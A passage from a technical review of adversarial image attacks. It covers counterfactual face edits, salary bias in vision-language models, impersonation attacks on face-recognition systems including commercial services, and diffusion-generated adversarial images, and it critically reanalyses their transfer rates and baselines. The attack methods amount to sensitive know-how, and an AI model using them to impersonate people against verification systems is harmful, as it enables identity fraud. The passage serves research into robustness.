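| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 15.3% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 20.4% |
| Pairing with a teacher | 93.1% | 4.4% | 10.9% |

Counterfactual pairing made the classifier less sensitive to sex and more sensitive to hair length. Jung and colleagues attribute this to sex and hair length both being shortcuts for guessing hair colour, so a classifier that loses one relies more on the other. Classifiers for the same task can therefore respond quite differently to the same edit, depending on how they were trained. The measure ignores the direction of each flip, so it doesn't show whether the three classifiers erred in the same direction.

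### Vision-language models

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, compared models that differ much more. They took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders. The background, clothes and pose stayed the same, though the editor could adjust the hairstyle if the face would otherwise look implausible. The race and gender came out as intended in 97.9% of the images.

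They gave the images to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2, and asked each to choose a salary band for the person shown. An edit usually moved the different models' salary answers in the same direction. Four of the models gave men higher salaries than women, and most non-white versions received lower salaries than the white ones. DeepSeek-VL2 gave nearly the same answer every time, so its results were uninformative. These faces aren't adversarial examples, because a photograph doesn't determine a salary and a changed answer therefore isn't an error.

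The models agreed less about education. GPT-5 and Llama chose higher levels for women, while Qwen chose higher levels for men. But when GPT-5 had to pick the more educated person from two versions of one photograph, it tended to pick the man. The same edit can therefore move one model's answers in opposite directions depending on how the question is asked, and two models that agree on one form of the question may disagree on another.

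### Averages and worst cases

An edit with a small average effect can still have a large effect on particular faces. *Explaining in Style* (2021) demonstrates this with StylEx, a method that trains a GAN to reproduce the features a classifier relies on. StylEx changes each of the GAN's style settings in turn, measures the average effect on the classifier's score over many images, and ranks the settings by that average. People could usually tell what the top settings did. For an age classifier, everyone who described the top setting used the word "glasses".

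The method can also choose settings for each image separately, adding the most effective one at each step until the classifier's answer flips. With up to ten settings, this flipped a gender classifier on 83.2% of 1,000 images and an age classifier on 93.9%. In one example, the five settings that most influenced one face were not those with the largest average effects. For a classifier of cats and dogs, increasing the number of available settings from ten to forty raised the share of flipped images from 25.0% to 94%. The flipped images are not all adversarial examples, because some of the edits may also change the answer people would give.

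*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* combines the two approaches. It searches for the most damaging strength of an edit on each face, then averages the change in the classifier's output to get a sensitivity score for the attribute. Because the score averages worst cases, it will generally be higher than the average effect of a fixed edit. Searching over several attributes together raised the flip rate further. With five attributes, including a fringe and pale skin, an age classifier's prediction flipped on 62.0% of faces. Adding beard, smiling and lipstick raised this to 91.0%. In a check with 34 people, 91% to 94% of answers about faces were that the edit had left the true label unchanged.

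The scores detect known weaknesses. When the team trained an age classifier on photographs in which nearly all the young people had a fringe and nearly all the older ones didn't, the fringe got the highest score. It also did so with a different editor, AttGAN. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (2024) found much the same influential attributes for a cat-and-dog classifier whether the editor was a GAN or a diffusion model. These checks suggest that the findings don't depend heavily on the editor. But neither these checks nor the StylEx experiments compare two classifiers on the same task, so they can't show whether an attribute shifts different classifiers' outputs in the same direction.

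An edit's average effect can be much smaller than the worst case over many edits. In an invented example, ten edits are applied to ten faces, and each edit flips classifier A's answer on exactly one face, a different one each time. Every edit has an average flip rate of 10%, yet a search that tries all ten succeeds on every face. Real edits overlap more than this. If each edit had an independent 10% chance of success on every face, a search over ten edits would succeed on 65% of faces (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a search over thirty on 96%. If all the edits flipped the same borderline face, the search would succeed on only 10% of faces, however many edits it tried.

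Suppose each edit also flips a second classifier, B, on exactly one of the ten faces. Each edit then has the same average effect on A and B. All ten images found by searching against A also fool B if each edit flips both classifiers on the same face, but none do if each edit flips them on different faces. The transfer rate between two classifiers can therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%, even when they have the same average sensitivity to every attribute.

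B's average flip rate can still serve as the no-search baseline in a transfer test. It would also help to know how often two classifiers fail on the same edited face. Balakrishnan and colleagues could have counted this without new images, because their two classifiers had already labelled the same 5,335 faces.

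## Face edits tried on recognition systems that were not used to make them

*SemanticAdv*, by Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, describes a search for edits that fool one classifier and tests of those edits on others, with unusually detailed results. The search by Joshi and colleagues did not include a second classifier, and Balakrishnan and colleagues used two classifiers without running a search.

They attacked identity verification instead of gender classification, and counted an edit as a success only if it impersonated one chosen target person. This test is demanding because damaging a face is unlikely, on its own, to make it match a particular stranger, although almost any damage can stop a system from recognising the face's owner.

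Qiu and colleagues used the attribute-conditioned editor described in *StarGAN* (2017), which they retrained on CelebA. They chose 17 attributes that shouldn't change who the person is, such as smiling, eyeglasses, pale skin and blond hair, and edited the faces of 1,280 people.

### Blending two versions of a face

The simplest search adjusts the strength of one attribute. If c is the list of original settings and c_new is the same list with one attribute changed, the search looks for a mixture

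c* = αc + (1 − α)c_new, with α between 0 and 1,

that brings the edited face close enough to the target. This almost never worked. It succeeded for 0.08% of the faces on a ResNet-101 model, which is one face in 1,280, and for 0.16% to 0.31% on three similar models. The threshold lets through 0.1% of all pairs of strangers anyway. The supplement to *SemanticAdv* also gives exactly the same four rates for plain edits at full strength, so searching over the strength seems to have gained nothing. With only one number to adjust, the face's embedding moves along a single curve, and that curve has no particular reason to pass near an unrelated person's embedding.

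Qiu and colleagues therefore worked inside the editor. Its encoder turns a photograph and its settings into a feature map, a three-dimensional grid of numbers, from which its decoder builds the new photograph. They computed one grid for the original settings and one for the changed settings, and blended the two:

f* = β ⊙ f_original + (1 − β) ⊙ f_edited.

The symbol ⊙ means that every number in the grid has its own weight in β, again between 0 and 1. The search uses gradients to adjust all the weights so as to minimise

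max(κ, distance to the target) + λ · roughness of β.

κ is the distance at which the search stops gaining from moving closer, and the roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring weights. On the ResNet-101 model, blending succeeded for every face when the threshold accepts 0.1% of strangers, and for 99.5% of faces when the threshold accepts 0.01%.

Blending gives the search far more freedom than a single attribute does. The grid has 512 channels of 28 by 28 numbers, which makes 401,408 weights. The photograph itself, at 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, has only 37,632 values. The search can therefore adjust almost eleven times as many numbers as a pixel-noise attack on the same image. (The original StarGAN has half as many channels at this point, which would still give more than five times as many.)

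Two rules limit this freedom. Each blended number must lie between its values in the original and edited grids, and the roughness penalty discourages differences between neighbouring weights. If the penalty made every channel uniform, only 512 free weights would remain. Even so, Qiu and colleagues attribute the success to the adversarial perturbations that the blending adds. The visible edit can't be what fools the model, because the plain edit adds the same glasses and almost never works. The blending therefore spreads a computed pattern through the visible edit. This pattern is probably coarser than ordinary pixel noise, since blurring and JPEG compression weakened it less than they weakened noise from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

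When Qiu and colleagues compared attributes at the stricter threshold, pale skin and eyeglasses worked more often than arched eyebrows or a slightly open mouth. They infer that the models are more robust to changes in local shapes than to changes in colour. But pale skin alters features across the whole face and arched eyebrows alter only a few, so pale skin may have worked more often because the search had more features to blend.

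### Transfer between four models

The four recognition models were two ResNet-50s and two ResNet-101s. One of each was trained with a softmax loss, the usual loss for classifiers, and the other with a cosine loss, which compares embeddings by the angle between them. All four were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs.

Qiu and colleagues tested the examples that fooled the source model on the other three models, with every model set to accept 0.1% of strangers. The table gives the share of these examples that each of the other models accepted, with the figure for Carlini-Wagner noise in brackets.

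| Source model | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-101, softmax | ResNet-50, cosine | ResNet-101, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | – | 16.9% (2.9%) | 16.6% (5.4%) | 12.0% (3.4%) |
| ResNet-101, softmax | 10.8% (3.2%) | – | 20.2% (7.9%) | 23.6% (8.0%) |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 2.3% (0.7%) | 3.0% (0.9%) | – | 4.0% (1.7%) |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 1.8% (0.5%) | 3.2% (1.1%) | 4.8% (2.0%) | – |

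Blended edits transferred between 1.8% and 23.6% of the time, and pixel noise between 0.5% and 8.0%. On average, blended edits transferred about three times as often (9.9% against 3.1%). The source model made a large difference, since examples from a cosine-trained model transferred at most 4.8% of the time.

The plain edits, made without a search, serve as a control. None of the four models accepted more than 0.31% of them, so the search accounts for nearly all of the transfer. But shared training photographs and similar designs may have helped the transfer.

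The comparison with noise is less secure because of how Qiu and colleagues counted successes. They made 17 blended images per face, one for each attribute, and counted the face as a success if any of the 17 fooled the model. The noise attack had only one image per face. By this count, the blended images fooled the source models for 100% of faces at the stricter threshold, but their success rate averaged over the attributes was only 76.6% to 95.6%. Noise succeeded every time, so it was the more reliable attack on those models.

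The paper doesn't state whether the transfer table also counts faces or counts separate images. If it counts faces, the 17 attempts per face could explain the whole advantage over noise. If each attempt had a 1% chance of transferring and the attempts were independent, 16% of faces would have at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁷). Attempts on one face are far from independent, so the real inflation would be smaller.

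The noise attack was also at a disadvantage because its loss penalised changes to pixel values. The blending had only the roughness penalty, so the blended images may have changed more.

### How much of the transfer comes from margin

Adversarial examples that barely fool the model they were made on may not fool others. *SemanticAdv* uses κ to control the distance by which an edited face clears the threshold for a match. The softmax-trained ResNet-101 accepts 0.1% of strangers at a threshold of 1.244 and 0.01% at 0.597. The search can stop once the edited face comes within κ of the target, so lowering κ from 1.244 to 0.597 means the face has to come about twice as close.

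Qiu and colleagues made a second set of examples at the stricter threshold and tested them on models that used the looser one. In this test, blended edits from the two softmax-trained models transferred 61.7% to 88.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% to 61.7% for noise with the same margin.

To separate the effect of the visible edit from that of the blending, they also ran a control in which they edited the face with StarGAN and then added Carlini-Wagner noise to the result. The next table shows results averaged over the three unseen models, for examples made on the softmax-trained ResNet-101.

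| Attack | Made at the looser threshold | Made at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6.4% | 57.5% |
| Edit, then noise | 8.8% | 62.7% |
| Blending | 18.2% | 86.2% |

The extra margin added 51 to 68 points to the transfer rate, depending on the attack. Editing the face before adding noise added only 2 to 5 points, and blending added another 9 to 24. Noise with a large margin transferred about three times as often as blended edits without one. The high transfer rates in the study therefore come mostly from the margin, and very little from the visible edit itself.

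When the unseen models also used the stricter threshold, the edits no longer had the extra margin, and almost none transferred. Blended edits never succeeded for eleven of the twelve pairs of models and succeeded 0.5% of the time for the twelfth. Transfer therefore depends as much on the threshold used to make the examples as on the one used to test them.

### Commercial services in 2020

Qiu and colleagues also submitted examples made on the softmax-trained ResNet-101 to two commercial face-verification services, Face++ and Aliyun. These tests are better evidence of how well the examples transfer in general, because the services presumably had different designs and training data. The table gives success rates at the threshold where, according to its documentation, each service accepts 0.1% of strangers. The margin grows from left to right.

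| Attack | Face++, small | Face++, medium | Face++, large | Aliyun, small | Aliyun, medium | Aliyun, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 9.2% | 28.6% | 37.2% | 2.0% | 10.5% | 18.0% |
| Edit, then noise | 15.9% | 35.4% | 47.5% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Blending | 20.0% | 58.3% | 67.7% | 4.0% | 24.0% | 36.5% |

Blending's best-known results, success rates of 67.7% on Face++ and 36.5% on Aliyun, are for the largest margin. At the smallest margin, it succeeded 20.0% of the time on Face++ and 4.0% on Aliyun, hardly more often than the control, noise on an edited face. At the largest margin, it beat the control by about 20 points on Face++ and 16.5 on Aliyun, which is too large a difference to be chance.

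Face++ accepted 2.0% of the unedited pairs and 4.2% of the plain edits, and Aliyun accepted 0.5% of each, so the services' ordinary errors explain little of the result. Still, 2.0% is twenty times the documented rate. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found a similar rate in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, where Face++ accepted 1.7% of 300 unaltered pairs of strangers. At the stricter Face++ threshold, where it accepted 0.5% of the unedited pairs, large-margin blending still succeeded 48.2% of the time and the control 26.0%.

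Carlini-Wagner noise is a weak baseline because it is not designed to transfer. Two noise attacks designed to transfer succeeded 53.9% and 56.1% of the time on Face++, and 29.5% and 30.0% on Aliyun. Blending beat the better of them by about 12 points on Face++ and 6.5 on Aliyun. Every Aliyun rate is a multiple of half a percent, which suggests a test of about 200 pairs. The standard error of a difference would then be nearly 5 points, so the lead there could be due to chance. On a third service, Microsoft Azure, blending succeeded 15.6% of the time and the better noise attack 12.0%.

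### What people saw

In the user study, 77 people saw an original photograph and its altered version for two seconds, then chose the one that looked more reasonable. If the two had looked equally natural, people would have picked the altered version half the time. They picked large-margin blended images 39.1% of the time and large-margin noise images 30.3%. Qiu and colleagues describe 39.1% as close to guessing, but the margin of error was only 2 points, so people could tell that something was wrong.

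Blended images with the smallest margin did better, at 45.4%. These images fooled Face++ 20.0% of the time and Aliyun 4.0%. So the examples that transferred best also looked the least natural.

The study also didn't ask participants whom the faces showed. An impersonation is an adversarial example only if people still see the edited face and the person it impersonates as different people. That is plausible here, since the blending uses only features from two versions of the same person's photograph.

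### Searches with fewer free numbers

Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, came closer to a purely semantic edit. They used StyleGAN to edit five attributes: smiling, glasses, moustache, pale skin and blur. Each attribute is a direction of 512 numbers in the generator's latent space. A small network adds an offset to that direction, and a penalty keeps the offsets small. Each step of the search updates the attribute that currently helps most. The search can change at most 2,560 numbers, compared with 401,408 for blending. But an offset can point away from the attribute's direction, so an edit labelled "moustache" may also reshape the nose or eyes.

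Jia and colleagues attacked two recognition models at a time and tested the resulting faces on a third, using 1,000 pairs of people from each of two datasets. Their thresholds were meant to accept 1% of strangers, a more lenient standard than the 0.1% in most of the tests by Qiu and colleagues.

| Attack | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD noise | 19.3–26.0% | 21.8–29.9% | 2.6–3.5% |
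| SemanticAdv, re-run | 8.5–10.3% | 13.9–19.4% | 5.8–9.0% |
| Adv-Attribute | 44.3–46.3% | 49.9–50.2% | 31.8–31.9% |

In this test, the blended edits transferred less often than pixel noise to two of the three models, the reverse of the original finding. The noise was very strong, since its limit of 0.3 is at least 38/255 on any usual pixel scale. Jia and colleagues also don't report the margin they used for the blended edits, which could change the result by more than 50 points in the original experiments.

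Their method did worse when another team re-ran it for *Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023), fooling source models about 85% of the time and unseen models only 22% to 32% of the time. That team was presenting a competing method, so it had little reason to tune this one.

Jia and colleagues also report success rates of 53.3% to 63.0% on an adversarially trained model, higher than on any ordinary one. They suggest that such training protects against pixel noise but not against attribute edits. However, even FGSM, a pixel-noise attack, succeeded at least 20% of the time on this model, compared with at most 5.1% on the ordinary ones. At its threshold, the model probably matches many photos of different people, whether or not they are edited. The study doesn't report match rates for unedited pairs, which would show whether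 this is the case.

### Make-up and other edits for privacy

Much of the later work is meant to protect people, who would alter their own photographs before posting them so that recognition systems could no longer identify them. Make-up suits this well because people vary their make-up anyway. AMT-GAN, the method in *Protecting Facial Privacy* (2022), copies make-up from a reference photograph while moving the face's embedding towards another person's. *DiffAM* (2024) does the same with a diffusion model.

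The make-up partly serves to hide the perturbation, as blended glasses do. *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (2024) describes such methods as hiding adversarial perturbations within the make-up, and attributes AMT-GAN's visible artefacts to a conflict between the two. It also reports that DiffProtect and Adv-Diffusion, which alter a diffusion model's latent code, produce images that look better but transfer poorly. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) changes facial expressions, and *Adv-TGD* (2026) uses text-guided diffusion. *Adv-TGD* follows the usual design of searching for an edit with three recognition models and testing it on a fourth.

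Parlayıcı and colleagues found that ten of 13 such methods had been tested with the same four thresholds, which date from 2021. These thresholds are meant to accept 1% of strangers, but the correct threshold depends on how the software prepares a photograph. Deployed systems locate the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotate, scale and crop the face to a standard position. Most of the published tests instead shrink the whole photograph to the size the model expects. This makes embeddings of different people more alike, because the photographs also share backgrounds and framing. The old thresholds accept 2.3% to 5.4% of strangers on whole photographs and 0.8% to 2.0% on properly aligned faces.

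The mistake roughly doubles the measured impersonation rates. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran AMT-GAN themselves, its average success on unseen models was 30.2% with the old thresholds and 14.1% with correct ones. DiffAM fell from 31.6% to 14.7%. (The DiffAM paper reports 75.8%, and Parlayıcı and colleagues could not fully explain the gap.) Rates rise when the threshold is too lenient because an edited face needs less similarity to its target to count as a match. About 14% is still well above the 1% of strangers that the models accept without any edit, so the edits still transfer to some extent.

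Jia and colleagues used three of the same thresholds. The MobileFace threshold is the most lenient on whole photographs, at 5.4%, and Adv-Attribute fooled MobileFace most often.

One advantage of make-up edits over noise was that they depended less on how the software resizes the photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the points at which the software samples the photograph by half a pixel of the resized image. This lowered the success of a standard noise attack by 44.5 to 55.5 points on three of four models, but lowered that of AMT-GAN by only 2.0 points and DiffAM by 1.2. Noise can depend on the exact sampling grid, so it transfers best between models that take images of the same size. This may explain why PGD did so badly on FaceNet in the experiments by Jia and colleagues. FaceNet takes images of 160 by 160 pixels, while IR152 and MobileFace both take 112 by 112. Semantic edits may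 therefore look better partly because the noise they are compared with is sensitive to resizing, and their advantage would shrink against noise designed to survive it.

### Edits that people no longer recognise

A privacy edit can also aim for dodging instead of impersonation. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested dodging with BoundStyle, an attack that changes a face's latent code in StyleGAN3 by at most a set distance. They compared it with DiffPrivate, which searches a diffusion model's latent code. The test used seven recognition models and 372 pairs of photographs from two datasets, with a threshold that accepts 1% of pairs of different people as matches.

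The transfer score is the success rate on an unseen model divided by the success rate on the source model, averaged over all pairs of models. BoundStyle scored 0.76 on one dataset and 0.86 on the other, while DiffPrivate scored 0.43 and 0.68. At its largest setting, BoundStyle fooled its source models about 54% and 63% of the time, so it fooled unseen models very roughly 41% and 54% of the time.

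The changes seem to be semantic. The main directions in which BoundStyle moved faces correspond to ageing, lighting, pose and face width. Filters such as blurring and JPEG compression restored at most 6 points of accuracy. Purifying the images with a diffusion model restored up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that DiffPrivate also adds imperceptible noise.

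Margin may again explain part of the difference in transfer. DiffPrivate normally stops as soon as it fools the source model, while BoundStyle is not described as doing so. When Shapira and colleagues switched off early stopping, DiffPrivate's score on the first dataset rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.61. They caution against comparing the two figures directly because the set-ups differ, but a larger margin would be expected to raise the score.

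Retraining a recognition model can overcome such edits. Shapira and colleagues retrained recognition models on BoundStyle images and then tested them on DiffPrivate images made for the original versions. One model's accuracy on these images rose from 38.0% to 88.9%. Someone who has already posted an edited photograph would have little protection against a system retrained like this.

A more basic problem is that the largest edits often make people think they are looking at someone else. In a study with 181 participants, people recognised about 85% of unedited pairs as the same person, but only 33.2% with BoundStyle at its largest setting and 47.0% with DiffPrivate at its largest. Shapira and colleagues measured transfer only at these settings. When attacked directly with BoundStyle, the seven models matched between 32.0% and 52.6% of the pairs, so nearly all of them did at least as well as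 the participants. For most of these pairs, a system that labelled the faces "different people" agreed with most human judges. At the smallest setting, people still recognised 64.8% of the pairs. A transfer test at that setting, limited to pairs that people match correctly, would be much more informative.

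## Images generated under the pull of a classifier

Attacks on face recognition usually start from a photograph, which limits how much the image can change. A generator can also create an image from scratch while a classifier's gradient steers it towards being misclassified. This allows a much wider search, but there is no original photograph to provide the true label or a baseline error rate. People therefore have to label the images, and the right baseline is the classifier's error rate on images that the same generator makes without the gradient.

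### A loss with three parts

The search that Song and colleagues ran on their GAN, g(z, y), starts at a random latent code z⁰, keeps the desired class y fixed and adjusts z to lower the loss

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and the three parts are:

- L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, y)), where f(t | ·) is the attacked classifier's confidence in a wrong class t, chosen in advance. This part falls as the classifier moves towards t.
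- L₁ = the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) over all entries of the code. This part stays at zero until an entry moves more than ε from its starting value. Without it, every search for a given class might end at the same picture.
- L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y)), where c is another classifier, which learned alongside the generator. This part rises when c no longer recognises the requested class.

L₂ is meant to protect the true label, but it can do so only if c and f make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues assume they mostly do. L₂ also works against transfer, because it steers the search away from any picture that fools both f and c. Song and colleagues used L₂ for faces and photographs of house numbers but not for the handwritten digits of MNIST, the only images on which they tested transfer.

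### What the success rate on faces counts

The target in the face experiment was an adversarially trained gender classifier that was right on 97.3% of real CelebA photographs. PGD noise fooled it 20.5% of the time, while generated faces had a success rate of 91.1%.

These two rates count different things, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't directly comparable. The search for a generated face restarts from a new random code until the classifier gives the wrong answer, so every finished face fools it. The 91.1% is the share of those faces that people labelled with the requested gender. PGD could only change fixed photographs within a small limit, and could not swap a difficult photograph for an easier one.

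The labels are also less certain than they appear from the 91.1% figure, since all five workers agreed on only about 55% of the generated faces. Song and colleagues do not report how often all five agreed on real portraits or on faces generated without the attack, so it is unclear whether the search favoured androgynous faces or the generator produces many of them anyway.

They also attacked two digit classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that noise below a set size can't change the answer on most images. For the stronger classifier, the proof limits the success rate of any noise attack to 5.8% if no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the range from black to white. People recognised the intended digit in 88.8% of the generated images that fooled this network. For the digit 1, the share was only 57.3%, so many of the images counted as successes no longer looked like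 a 1 to people. The proof still holds, because it covers only noise added to existing images.

PGD could match these success rates only with much heavier noise, which made its digits easier to pick out in the spot-the-fake test. For the stronger network, workers picked out PGD's digits 87.6% of the time and the generated ones 78.2%, a smaller gap than for the weaker network. The generated digits looked more natural than PGD's but still much less natural than real ones. The test covered only digits, so nobody measured how real the generated faces looked.

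### Transfer between digit classifiers

To test transfer, Song and colleagues took digits generated to fool one adversarially trained network and kept the roughly 7,700 images that people had labelled as the intended digit. They gave these to five other classifiers, then repeated the test with a version of the attack that also adds noise. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

| Unseen classifier | Unaltered digits | Generated, no noise | Generated, with noise |
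|---|---|---|---|
| Source design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Certified, weaker proof | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Certified, stronger proof | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without noise, the two ordinary networks were still right on 93% to 95% of the images, so few of the errors transferred. Noise lowered their accuracy by another 17 to 19 points. The noise could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range, which is easy to see. There was no control with random noise of that size, so some of the extra errors may come from general damage to the image.

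The certified networks lost the most accuracy on noise-free images, with drops of 14 and 19 points. They may simply be worse at classifying unusual handwriting, since they were also slightly less accurate on unaltered digits.

### How noise hides in a realistic picture

AdvDiff, a 2024 method by Dai, Liang and Xiao, applies the idea to diffusion models. At each denoising step, the diffusion model moves the image towards the requested class, such as "tiger". AdvDiff also moves it along the gradient of the classifier's score for a wrong class, such as "toilet paper".

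The result may contain no visible trace of toilet paper. Collins and colleagues suggest this happens because ordinary classifiers have pixel-noise adversarial examples very close to almost every realistic image. The diffusion model keeps the picture near realistic tigers, while the gradient moves it toward the nearest image that the classifier labels "toilet paper", so the result can be a tiger with faint noise on it. That would explain the faint noise pattern in their comparison of pictures generated with and without the push.

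Standard classifier guidance, which steers a diffusion model towards a class the user wants, avoids much of this problem. Its classifier is trained on noisy images, which makes it less sensitive to faint patterns. An attacker can't choose a classifier this way, because the attack has to use the gradients of the network it is meant to fool.

### How NatADiff works

NatADiff, the method of Collins and colleagues, is designed to put visible features of the wrong class into the picture. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and takes 200 denoising steps. For a tiger that a classifier should label "toilet paper", it works as follows:

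1. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one. The classifier scores this estimate, because it never learned to read half-finished pictures.
2. NatADiff makes several altered copies of the estimate, for example by cropping or rotating it, and averages the classifier's scores over them. It then takes the gradient g of the averaged score for "toilet paper" and scales it to length one. Faint noise usually loses its effect when the image shifts or turns, so the gradient favours features that survive these changes, such as a white roll or a quilted texture.
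3. The diffusion model receives two prompts, "tiger" and "toilet paper and tiger". The mixed prompt steers the picture towards the overlap between the classes.
4. During part of the process, the method adds noise back and repeats each step, five times in all, so that the diffusion model can repair damage from the push.
5. If the classifier doesn't label the finished picture "toilet paper", the method starts again with a stronger push, for up to five attempts.

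The noise that the model removes at each step is

e = e₀ + ω(1 − μ)·v_true + ρμ·v_mix − sβ·g.

Here e₀ is the model's estimate of the noise without a prompt, v_true is the change that "tiger" makes to this estimate, and v_mix is the change that the mixed prompt makes. The classifier's push has strength s, and β is the noise level at that step. Collins and colleagues set ω and ρ to 7.5 and μ to 0.2, so the mixed prompt gets a fifth of the weight. With μ at zero and no altered copies, the formula is essentially AdvDiff's.

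They tried two ways of choosing the wrong class. One picks it at random. The other, which they call untargeted, picks the class whose name is closest to the true one in CLIP's text embedding. Both aim at a particular class, but any wrong answer counts as a success.

In an ablation on ResNet-50 with random wrong classes, images made with both the altered copies and the mixed prompt fooled eight unseen networks 51.8% of the time on average. The rate fell to 46.7% without the mixed prompt and to 42.4% without the altered copies. Raising μ to 0.5 increased the rate to 65.9%, but some pictures then showed both objects, or only the wrong one. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 partly because they saw neither problem at that setting.

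This ablation also makes transfer harder to interpret, because the mixed prompt doesn't use the source classifier. If the prompt puts toilet paper next to a tiger, many classifiers may label the image "toilet paper", whether or not they share any weakness with ResNet-50. Images made with the mixed prompt and no classifier would show how much of the effect comes from the prompt alone.

### Transfer without the source model

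Collins and colleagues include the source model in their published averages. The table below leaves it out and gives the mean error rate of the eight other networks on images made using ResNet-50. "Plain guidance" is their own version of AdvDiff.

| Attack | Starts from | ResNet-50 wrong | Eight unseen networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Photograph | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| PGD | Photograph | 99.4% | 7.3% |
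| AutoAttack, a stronger noise attack | Photograph | 100% | 8.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | Photograph | 74.8% | 30.0% |
| DiffAttack | Photograph | 92.5% | 41.6% |
| ACA | Photograph | 78.8% | 49.6% |
| Plain guidance, random class | Nothing | 99.6% | 31.4% |
| Plain guidance, similar class | Nothing | 99.9% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random class | Nothing | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar class | Nothing | 99.3% | 64.3% |

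PGD noise hardly transfers, since the unseen networks misclassify 7.3% of PGD images compared with 5.7% of the clean photographs. The rate for NatADiff is far higher, at 64.3%, but the clean photographs are the wrong baseline for it because NatADiff generates new images instead of altering those photographs as PGD does. An unseen network may misclassify a generated image for reasons unrelated to the attack.

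### What unguided pictures would score

Collins and colleagues don't report how often the networks misclassify images that Stable Diffusion generates without guidance from a classifier. Two of their other experiments suggest a rate of around 30%.

In one test of defences, each network averaged its predictions over cropped, rotated and grey versions of every picture, which removes most of the effect of faint noise. On the pictures made by plain guidance with random wrong classes, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 99.6% to 35.2%. The average for networks the attack had never used hardly changed, from 31.4% to 30.4%. ResNet-50 then did only slightly worse than those networks, so the remaining errors probably come from the pictures themselves.

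The other experiment varied the strength of the push. With the push at a fifth of its usual starting strength and ViT-H, a very large transformer, as the source model, NatADiff fooled ViT-H on 30% of 50 pictures. The eight other networks were wrong on between 24% and 34%. The push evidently had little effect on ViT-H, yet all nine networks made many errors. The pictures were still made with the mixed prompt, and 50 is a small sample, but the rate agrees with the other estimate.

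A rate this high is plausible because the prompts contained only class names. The prompt "crane" can produce a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. The generator may also draw the wrong breed when the prompt names a rare terrier. A classifier that labels such a picture correctly would still be counted as fooled, because its label doesn't match the prompt.

To check the labels, Collins and colleagues showed 22 participants 60 pictures each and asked whether each picture contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. Participants chose the true class 91% of the time, the wrong class 7% and neither 2%. But the test covered only 148 easily recognised classes, because untrained people can't tell many of the others apart. The results are therefore weak evidence about the classes where the generator is most likely to draw the wrong thing. This gap matters most for the version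 with similar wrong classes, because its mixed prompt may name two breeds that few people could distinguish.

If the baseline is about 30%, NatADiff with random wrong classes adds roughly 20 points. For similar classes, NatADiff beats plain guidance towards the same kind of class, the best available comparison, by 25 points. Neither difference isolates the source classifier's contribution, because both include the effect of the mixed prompt.

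Comparing source models gives a better idea of that contribution. With similar wrong classes, the average transfer rate is 64.3% from ResNet-50, 63.4% from Inception-v3 and 66.0% from ViT-H. These networks have very different designs, so most of the transfer doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. Transfer is 6 to 10 points higher when the source is from the same family as the model being tested. ResNet-152 misclassifies 72.1% of the images made on ResNet-50, compared with about 65.5% of those made on the other two. An adversarially trained Inception network misclassifies 75.7% when the source is Inception-v3 and about 66% otherwise.

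Purification with another diffusion model, which adds noise to each image and then removes it, suggests that visible content explains most of the transfer. It lowered ResNet-50's error rate on the similar-class images from 99.3% to 71.3%, but the average for unseen networks only from 64.3% to 59.2%. Fine detail evidently still helped to fool the source model, and it contributed little to the errors of the others. (Purification also damages images, so the true effect of the fine detail may be larger.)

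Artefacts inflate at least one result. With ViT-H as the source, random wrong classes gave a higher transfer rate than similar ones, 70.0% against 66.0%, the reverse of the pattern for the other two sources. Collins and colleagues attribute this to image artefacts. They say ViT-H separates unrelated classes well, so the diffusion model had difficulty producing a realistic picture that would fool it, and the resulting artefacts "artificially inflate" the success rate. The Fréchet distance from ordinary photographs was 88.0 for the random-class pictures and 53.9 for the similar-class ones. They say the problem is limited to this setting, but random classes also raised the distance for the other two source models, from about 51 to about 66, so milder damage may have added some errors there too.

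A smaller experiment on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, had lower background errors. Collins and colleagues made five pictures per breed, 185 in total, with a ResNet-50 as the source. Plain guidance fooled two unseen networks 17% to 20% of the time, while NatADiff with similar breeds fooled them 35.7% and 37.3% of the time, a gap too large to be chance. The researchers didn't ask people whether the pictures still showed the right breed, which is a serious omission when the prompt mixes two similar breeds.

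### One method with three transfer rates

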